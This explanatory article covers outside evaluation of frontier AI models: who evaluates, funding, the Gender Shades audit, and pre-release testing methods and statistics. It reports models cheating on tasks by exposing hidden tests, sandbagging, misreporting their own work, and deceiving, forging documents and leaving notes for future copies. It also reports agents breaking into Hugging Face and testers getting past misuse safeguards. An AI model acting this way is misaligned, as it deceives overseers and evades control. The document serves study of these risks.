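# Outside Technical Experts in the Evaluation of AI Systems

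## What is outside evaluation of AI, and who does it?

Outside evaluation of AI is the assessment of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, by people the company does not employ or control. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI gave METR, a Californian research non-profit, access to its model GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR (2026) ran the model on a set of software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither number robust. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had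 shared and on the long-term trend in AI, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not fully automate AI research. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its account before publication.

### Basic terms

A model is the trained core of an AI system. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The system is the model plus the software, tools and safeguards around it. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, evidently without the usual guard rails.

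An evaluation is a test or study of what a system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Red-teaming is a kind of evaluation in which the tester tries to make a system or safeguard fail in order to find its weaknesses. Developers publish a system card alongside a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra mentions both internal and external attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or get it past its safeguards. In a risk report, the developer goes further and argues, with evidence, that the risks from its systems are acceptable. Outsiders may supply results for either document or assess it.

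### Company tests, contract work and audits

Developers test their own models first. Their staff know the systems best and can see things that outsiders can't, but they also have to meet a launch date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign it off early. Rumman Chowdhury, speaking as chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

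An outside contractor who runs tests that the developer designed, and returns the results for the developer to interpret, adds skill and working hours but no separate judgement. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluators by their control over the work. They use their own judgement about methods and about what the results mean, and they communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and funds. They also need the means to run and repeat the tests. The paper's example is a 2025 exercise by an international network of government institutes. Kenyan researchers built new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and no document shows that Kenya ran the models.

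By that standard, independence comes in degrees, and METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol falls somewhere in the middle. METR used its own tasks and reached its own conclusions, and says it changed none of them after OpenAI's review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight.

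An auditor must say whether a company meets a criterion, such as its own safety policy or a regulation, using information that the public does not have, whereas an evaluator can simply report a measurement, such as a time horizon of 11 hours. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at whole companies, because a model that its developer uses internally and never releases can still do harm. They propose four levels of assurance, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level. As of January 2026, they placed the best current practice at the lowest level and considered the top two not yet feasible.

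None of these exercises certifies that a system is safe. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's institute, UK AISI, judged the science too young to support such certification in 2024, and described an evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

### The evaluators and their money

METR is the best documented of the non-profits. It depends on donations. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they measure model use. METR specialises in testing what models can do over long stretches of work without help. It sometimes tests models without the developer's involvement, as it did with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025.

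Other groups cover other risks. Apollo Research (2024) described itself as an evaluation organisation for risks from "deceptively aligned" AI, meaning systems that appear to share their developers' aims but do not. It was first funded by philanthropic grants and now also offers a monitoring product, Watcher. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, builds tools for studying how models behave, and SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, has a test of practical virology knowledge. Both non-profits receive philanthropic funding, which Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls unpredictable and too small for the job.

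Government institutes run on public money and can bring in knowledge of national security threats that private groups lack. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research body inside the British science department. It has measured AI hacking skills since 2023, so when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it could compare the result with those of several years of earlier models (UK AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). Its weakness is that it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

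The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 NIST (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. The centre is independent of companies, but this does not protect it from politics. According to an Associated Press story of November 2026, which PBS News carried as *AP sources* (2026), officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026),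 adds that the centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

Academics are funded by university salaries and research grants. They bring methods from many fields and have a professional interest in publishing, but they usually lack access. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products.

Security firms are businesses funded by clients' fees and investors' money. One of them, Irregular, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on attacks against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Few AI researchers could have built this test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used products.

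Accounting firms mainly offer expertise in audit procedure, and the clients they examine normally pay them. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a paper from the AI auditing firm BABL AI, recommends the accountants' standard ISAE 3000. The standard assigns separate roles to the party responsible for the thing being examined, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work, and the practitioner who carries it out. It does not specify the criteria for a good AI system, and choosing those criteria requires knowledge of AI.

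Finally, developers consult individual specialists, such as biologists, on particular questions. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, both individuals and organisations. Some decline, and OpenAI says that no payment depends on the result.

### Three uses of an outsider

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, distinguishes three functions of these assessments: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example of each.

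Confirmation means examining work that the developer has already done. The assessor may re-run a test, review its design, or check the reasoning that leads from the results to the claim of safety. OpenAI needed this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and train further. OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, to find out what a malicious user could achieve by doing the same. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing assessors its methods and results and collecting their recommendations. It changed its procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations. Such a review can expose a badly designed test, but the Forum concedes that it cannot catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test.

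Outsiders make an evaluation more robust by using their own methods. They may measure a model's abilities in a different way or attack its safeguards as a criminal would. Before the release of GPT-5, METR measured the model's time horizon and SecureBio's virology test measured its biological knowledge, alongside OpenAI's internal evaluations. A result is more reliable when two teams reach it by different methods, and a disagreement may reveal a risk that the developer's tests missed. However, outside methods vary in quality, and few people know both a dangerous subject and how to draw out a model's full ability in it.

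Supplementation fills gaps in the developer's expertise. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited specialists to work through biological scenarios they had devised themselves, using a "helpful-only" model, one that answers any request, however harmful. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming because the specialists were judging the value of the model's help, not trying to break a particular safeguard. Of the three functions, supplementation is the closest to contract work. The specialists' scores did more to improve OpenAI's judgement than to check it, because they were one input to an assessment that the company designed and concluded.

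### From GPT-4 to the inside of the company

OpenAI says it has supported outside testing of early checkpoints since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. METR, then a team within the Alignment Research Center, evaluated GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in partnership with the companies and published its account the same month. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and eight more followed in September. They promised security testing before release, partly by independent experts, and help for outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities afterwards.

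Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have since set up similar bodies. Evaluators now had more models to choose from than they could test. Some tested models that were already public. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents METR's evaluations of public models on skills that could speed up AI research. When companies gave evaluators early access to a model, it was often to the final checkpoint, shortly before launch.

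During 2026 several evaluators came to regard testing the final model before release as too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites a July break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which happened well before there was a final checkpoint to test. Apollo also argues that many risks depend on a company's controls and procedures as much as on the model, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. When evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had similarly concluded that a test before release cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade the company's monitoring, because finding out takes deep access to internal systems. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers had by then spent weeks inside Anthropic testing such monitoring. In October, UK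 AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise placed the newer risks in the development of AI itself.

Testing before release continues all the same. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, used the British institute's pre-release tests to follow how easily monitors can catch a misbehaving model, and found that many of the properties they rely on are weakening. The main forms of outside evaluation now run side by side:

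| Form | When | What the evaluator can use | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Usually the last weeks before launch | A late checkpoint, sometimes without safeguards | A report, or a summary in the system card |
| Expert probing | Before release | A model with few or no refusals | Scores and comments for the developer |
| Review of the developer's claims | Before or after release | The developer's methods, results and reasoning | Recommendations or a written opinion |
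| Embedded assessment | During development and internal use | Internal systems, staff and documents | Findings on the company's controls |
| Audit, as Brundage and colleagues propose it | At intervals, and after major changes | Non-public records, systems and interviews | A judgement against stated criteria |
| Testing after release | Any time after launch | The public product, or weights anyone can download | A public report, such as that of Kinniment and colleagues |
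| Incident investigation | After a failure | Whatever logs and records the company shares | An account of what happened and why |

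## What do outsiders find, and does it change what developers do?

The argument for outside evaluation combines several claims that each need different evidence. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) expect outsiders to reduce conflicts of interest, bring different methods, uncover blind spots and strengthen public trust. Developers give similar reasons. OpenAI, for example, has written that outside assessments help to validate safety claims and "protect against blind spots".

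Delaying a model's release costs its developer money, so the developer has a motive to test it leniently and interpret the results favorably. If this motive affects evaluations, developers should tend to publish better results than outsiders get from the same product.

Staff acting in good faith can also miss faults, because people who have built a system together share ideas about how it is likely to fail and test for those failures. Evidence of this would be a fault that competent internal testing missed and outsiders then found.

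Evaluating some risks requires expertise that a developer cannot easily hire. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile, on a classifier that flags conversations suggesting nuclear misuse. Anthropic now runs it on Claude's traffic. The agency's knowledge clearly shaped the product, although the evidence that the classifier works well is Anthropic's own early data. But the agency did not have to be independent of Anthropic, since an employee with the same knowledge could have done the same work.

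The last claim concerns the public, which cannot see most of the evidence about a model and would struggle to interpret it. METR produced two estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, and either number alone would have misled people. METR published both with an explanation of the gap, and the trade publication eWeek reported the warning to a wider readership in July 2026. An outsider can only inform the public this way if it is free to publish, since a confidential review may correct a company's blind spot but informs nobody outside the company.

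### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best measurement of whether outside scrutiny changes products comes from face analysis. In April and May 2017, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. They were sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product was called Face++. The researchers had the same access as any customer, sending in pictures and reading the labels that came back. None of the companies' documentation gave accuracy figures on the existing tests for this task.

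Those existing tests would have been a poor guide anyway, because about 80% and 86% of the people in the two collections of faces that Buolamwini and Gebru examined had lighter skin. They assembled a new collection from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their majority populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each person to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification of skin. The researchers called the first three types lighter and the other three darker.

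Across all the faces, the products were right 88% to 94% of the time, which a company could easily have presented as good enough to sell. The errors fell very unevenly:

| Product, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
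| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the test set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the mistakes. One possible explanation was picture quality, since the photographs from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South Africans, because their photographs were sharp and consistent and their skin tones varied widely. Microsoft's product labelled every man and every lighter-skinned woman in this group correctly, but mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

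The researchers sent the paper to the companies in December 2017, with the company names left out, and published it with the names in February 2018. IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft 189 and Megvii 190. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the new versions in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, August 2018 | Error on everyone, August 2018 |
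|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% | 8.7% |

This comes close to an experiment because Raji and Buolamwini used the same faces in both tests and had a comparison group of companies selling the same kind of product. Nobody had given the companies the test set between tests, which made it harder for them to train a product to pass. IBM and Microsoft also referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is direct evidence of a link.

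The comparison group is weak. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so there is no way to tell how fast they were improving, and Kairos had responded publicly to Gender Shades, so it was already under some of the same pressure. The audited companies may also have been planning updates anyway, and errors on darker-skinned women had by far the most room to fall. Still, it would be quite a coincidence for three companies to fix the same neglected fault within seven months for unrelated reasons. Amazon's product also still made nearly as many mistakes on darker-skinned women as IBM's and Megvii's had before the audit. The audit most likely led the companies to fix the fault sooner.

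The follow-up is also relevant to conflicts of interest. IBM had tested its new version on its own reconstruction of the Gender Shades faces and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%, because they counted all the product's answers, while IBM had counted only those with a confidence score above 99%. The threshold made IBM's reported error rate about a fifth of theirs, though a company might have honest reasons for using one.

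The case applies only partly to frontier models. Gender Shades publicly named three competitors, and *The New York Times* covered it, so each company had reason to fear that a rival would fix the problem first. The case is therefore better evidence for published audits of competing products than for a confidential review of one company's model. One of the two researchers, Gebru, worked at Microsoft Research, so the audit was not strictly an outside audit for Microsoft. The repair was also narrow. When NIST later tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two pictures show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

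### The advice against Claude Opus 4

No case involving frontier models has been measured as well. In the best-known one, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception, and published Apollo's summary in the system card released with the model in May 2025. In invented situations where deceiving people would help it reach a goal, the checkpoint deceived them more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice and did not think the model could cause a catastrophe this way, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy the checkpoint, even internally.

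Anthropic put most of the behaviour down to the early versions being far too obedient to harmful system prompts, which it had also seen in its own tests. System prompts are the standing instructions that a business gives a model before users arrive. While investigating, Anthropic's staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. They did not think this was the only cause, and they had to change the later stages of training in several ways before the problem largely went away. Anthropic then released the corrected model.

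The system card does not show that Anthropic acted because of Apollo's warning. Anthropic says that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" what Anthropic's own staff had observed. Nothing in the card suggests that Anthropic would have released the early checkpoint without Apollo's warning, or that Apollo's work led anyone to the missing data. Apollo may have added urgency, or confidence that the problem was real, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much.

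The treatment of the final model is more troubling. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on it, and relied on similar scenarios of its own to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market. Only Anthropic vouched for the fix, although an outsider had helped to establish the fault. A second round of outside tests would have been worthwhile because a defect this obvious can hide subtler ones. Once the model's tendency to obey almost any instruction was gone, Apollo could have looked for deception with other causes.

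Anthropic had a fair objection to taking the results at face value. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some used toy company names that made the situation look artificial. But artificial tests can still be used to compare models, and Anthropic itself called the increase over an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, highly concerning.

The benefit to the public is clearer. Readers got the outsider's own words, including the advice not to deploy, when Anthropic could have summarised the episode in a sentence about early problems and later fixes.

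### Changes to safeguards and to a release

Evidence of a direct effect is stronger for safeguards, because a tester can report a specific weakness and the developer can fix it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI, the American government centre, found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using. CAISI had early access but found the flaws in the released version, so OpenAI's own testing had not caught them. OpenAI fixed both within one business day.

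CAISI nearly missed the danger because it first believed that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It later found that an attacker could get past those protections by combining the flaws, which were conventional, with a method of misleading the AI agent. Its team included specialists in ordinary computer security and in AI agents. The case is good evidence for the claims about blind spots and missing expertise, since a team with only one of these skills could easily have stopped too early.

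Starting in May 2025, UK AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened them in response. This continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes in the products, in the enforcement of OpenAI's policies and in the training of the classifiers that detect misuse. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated methods and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker first. The institute agreed that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. The number of reports overstates the danger averted, though, because UK AISI could see internal information and OpenAI had switched off its account bans. Without those advantages, a criminal would have found some of the weaknesses very hard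 to discover.

The deepest change on record is at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers developed a general method of getting harmful exchanges past the company's misuse detection. Anthropic decided that the design was at fault and restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking only that method.

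Outsiders have also shaped the evidence behind a release. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI ran a worst-case experiment on deliberately dangerous versions of the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the experiment, reports that these versions performed worse than its model o3, which was itself below the company's "High" level of biological and hacking capability. The result contributed to the decision to release. METR (2025) reviewed the method beforehand and produced 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and the internal group that advises on safety decisions. OpenAI changed the experiment by adopting some of the outside recommendations it received, but there is no public sign that the reviewers affected the release decision. They had little opportunity to, because OpenAI had set narrow limits on the review and METR was assessing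 the experiment, not whether to release the model.

### Reasons for doubt

Developers know their systems better than outsiders do, and they have more time and computing power. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, accepts outside assessment as a complement to internal work but not as a replacement. The case of Claude Opus 4 supports this view, because Apollo could observe the deception, but only someone with access to Anthropic's training records could have discovered the missing dataset. But CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent even though OpenAI knew the system better. Developers can also share part of their advantage with outsiders. Both OpenAI and Anthropic report that government testers found more when they received internal documents and unprotected versions of the models.

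Outside testers can also cause accidents. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that Irregular, one of its outside testers, had set up a test environment incorrectly, so models that were supposed to be cut off from the internet could reach it. Such accidents are a real risk of giving more organisations access to powerful models, but they also happen in developers' own evaluations. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI evaluation.

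Outside tests may mostly repeat what the developer already knows, but a routine confirmation still has some value if the tester could have reached and published the opposite conclusion. If outside tests always produced surprises, that would suggest the developer's own testing was very poor. In November 2025 METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend. Nothing visible changed as a result. METR was only partly free to publish a different conclusion, because its account needed the approval of OpenAI's legal and communications staff. The Forum notes that outsiders who repeat a test using the developer's written procedure often discover errors in the original set-up, or find that small changes in wording alter the result.

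The evidence of success comes largely from the companies that it makes look good. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts of the government testing on the same day, 12 September 2025. NIST, CAISI's parent body, credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. The UK AI Security Institute did the same. The evaluators therefore support the general account, but no one outside can count the findings that a developer ignored, disputed or fixed too slowly. Two cases are less open to the suspicion of selective reporting, because Anthropic published advice that embarrassed it and OpenAI listed recommendations that it had rejected. The suspicion does not apply to Gender Shades, because the researchers chose what to publish.

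The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has compared similar frontier releases with and without outside review. The frontier cases all describe what happened after an outsider reported something, so they can't establish what the developer would have done otherwise. A proper comparison would be difficult because there are few releases, they differ in many ways, and developers may seek more review for the models that worry them most, which would make reviewed models look worse.

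A smaller step, well within evaluators' reach, would be to run the same private test on an early checkpoint, the released model, and competitors' models that had no outside review, much as Raji and Buolamwini did with facial analysis systems. That would at least show whether faults that outsiders report disappear faster than faults they don't report. This comparison may become harder as more releases go through outside review, because fewer unreviewed models will be left. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators.

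## How do outsiders test a model before release?

A pre-release test begins with an agreement about what to find out and usually ends with a short summary in the system card. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the stages in between well, because METR published what it received from OpenAI, how it scored the model and where the measurement failed. METR did not say how many days it had or how many tasks it ran, but figures of that kind are available for its evaluations of Anthropic's models from the same summer and autumn.

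### The question and the contract

Nobody can test whether a model is safe in general, so the evaluator and the developer first agree on a narrower question. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR focused on what the model could do and spent little effort on its alignment, meaning whether its aims match those its developers intended. METR thinks models' limited ability is still the main thing preventing a catastrophe. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR excluded any verdict on alignment or on the thresholds in Anthropic's own policies.

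UK AISI designs its tests around a specific way a model could cause harm. If the concern is a beginner with criminal plans, it wants the test questions to sound like a beginner's, and suggests taking them from recorded conversations with such people. In 2024 it also hoped eventually to decide before testing which scores would count as alarming. That would make it harder to change the threshold after seeing the results.

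The evaluator then signs a non-disclosure agreement. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, even an unreleased model's outputs count as confidential.

### Receiving the model

OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which lets outside software send inputs to a model running on the developer's computers. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up Codex, its software for running models as coding agents, and answered a questionnaire about the company's main claims.

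Outsiders sometimes rely more on documents than on testing the model themselves. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR supplemented this with its own tests over 10 business days. This is a sensible use of a short period, but any error in Anthropic's scores could carry over into METR's conclusion.

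The evaluator may also receive a different version from the one customers get. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November. By then METR was calling the version it had tested "Model 3 Early". Its test could not cover anything Anthropic changed after that version.

### Tasks, tools and elicitation

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard suite of software tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. UK AISI often hides a piece of text, called a flag, in a target computer and checks whether the model can find it, which makes scoring automatic. It also runs its tests on people or other models, because a score means little without a comparison.

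Evaluators used to test models mostly as chatbots, by asking a question and grading the answer. OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), explains why this method no longer works for agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. An agent's performance depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools, memory and chances to retry.

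A harness can greatly change how often a model completes a task. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. If a single error ruins the task, the model finishes it only 35% of the time. If the harness lets the model detect each error and retry that step once, with the same 90% chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the same model finishes the task about 90% of the time. A chatbot-style test can make a capable agent look harmless because it gives the model no second try, no tools and no way to act on what it learns along the way.

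Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. UK AISI's methods include rewording the instructions, adjusting the model's settings, training it further on similar tasks, getting round its safeguards and building a better harness. The institute tunes these methods on one set of tasks and scores the model on another, because using the same tasks for both would overestimate the model's abilities. In 2024 it thought a determined user could still get much more out of a model than it had.

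A model's score also depends on its computing budget. When UK AISI raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to describe such a score as a lower bound. For its own models, it asks evaluators who test capability to run at least a baseline in Codex.

OpenAI also asks evaluators to state which claim a test supports, because the right set-up depends on the claim. To show what a model can do, the evaluator needs the strongest credible harness and budget. To compare two models, the evaluator must hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and choose the harnesses in advance, even if that understates what one model can do. To test safeguards, the evaluator should attack as well as the relevant adversary could with a stated budget. The report should give the tools,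 settings, number of attempts, cost and the evaluator's checks on the result.

OpenAI has an interest in how others test its products, but it does not appear to be seeking lenient tests, since most of this advice would make its models look more capable and so more dangerous. The guidance leaves open how to test for misalignment, where a better harness may also change how a model misbehaves.

### Scoring and checking

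Software can score a task that has one right answer. UK AISI has another model grade open-ended answers against an expert's marking scheme, and calibrates that model against human graders. The evaluator then has to check whether the scores mean what they appear to mean.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the difficulty came from cheating, which METR defines broadly. It counts as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case the model packed code into its interim submissions that exposed the task's hidden tests. Besides counting such runs as failures or as successes, METR tried discarding them:

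| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the runs in which the model cheated was not a neutral choice, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the interval around the estimate is more than five years of full-time work. An earlier model, GPT-5.4, caused less trouble. When human reviewers excluded its cheating, its estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6.

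OpenAI wants evaluators to review samples for other faults every time they run an assessment. A model may have seen the answers in training or find them online, which inflates its score. The score is too low if the model refuses a task it could do, or if the task is impossible because a file is missing or the answer key is wrong. A model may also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

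A model's account of its own work can mislead even careful reviewers. While testing Claude Fable 5.2, the researcher peralice at first took the automatic grader's cheating flags for bugs because the model's descriptions of its work seemed so honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code (peralice, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026).

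### From report to system card

METR drafts its summary, the developer reviews it, and METR approves the final text. For the Claude models, Anthropic could also edit the draft. The front of the system card can leave out much of what the final text contains.

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it made poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities without more hard tasks. Anthropic wrote in its system card that the model was well below its human engineers and on the expected trend, and that METR's testing was "consistent with this conclusion". That is accurate, but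 because the testing set no upper limit, its results would also be consistent with a more capable model.

There is a similar gap between METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's. METR did not believe that the model reached "Critical", the top level of risk from AI self-improvement in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model did not reach "High", the level below, but METR's published conclusion does not show whether that is true.

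### How long evaluators get

METR had 10 business days each with Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. In 2024 UK AISI estimated how long tests of different depths take. A light, automated round takes a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. A round that adds manual elicitation and new attacks takes one to two weeks of testing. Full expert red-teaming, or a study of whether people do better with the model's help, can take several weeks. By these estimates, 10 business days (two weeks) is enough for the first two kinds of testing but probably not for the third.

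The institute planned to save time by starting with light tests and running deeper ones only when the light tests found something worrying. This plan depends on the light tests catching the first signs of danger, and the institute did not yet know how often they would miss them.

Developers also release models quickly. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, counted 42 days between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and 60 days between Opus 5 and 5.5. A test lasting several weeks would take up much of that time. These short intervals suggest that evaluators are under pressure, but they do not establish that evaluators have less time than they did in 2025. Published figures are too incomplete to show that, and UK AISI was already describing tight pre-release timelines in 2024.

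Developers could let outsiders start testing sooner. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reported in September that OpenAI had promised to do this but had not named a partner or set terms of access. Starting early would give evaluators time to build tasks and learn how a model tends to behave. They would still have to test the final version, because further training can change the behaviour they measured.

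### What a clean result proves

Testers have time for only so many trials, which limits what they can conclude from seeing no failures. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of uses, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, because any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

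After 300 clean trials, the true failure rate could therefore still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. To see what time is worth, imagine a team that has to read every transcript and gets through 30 a day:

| Working days | Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Possible failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 2% | 20,000 |
| 10 | 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
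| 20 | 600 | 0.5% | 5,000 |

The team would need three million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure in a million. At 30 a day, that is about 400 years of work. Automatic graders are much faster, but the bound then depends on how many failures they miss, and it doubles if they miss half.

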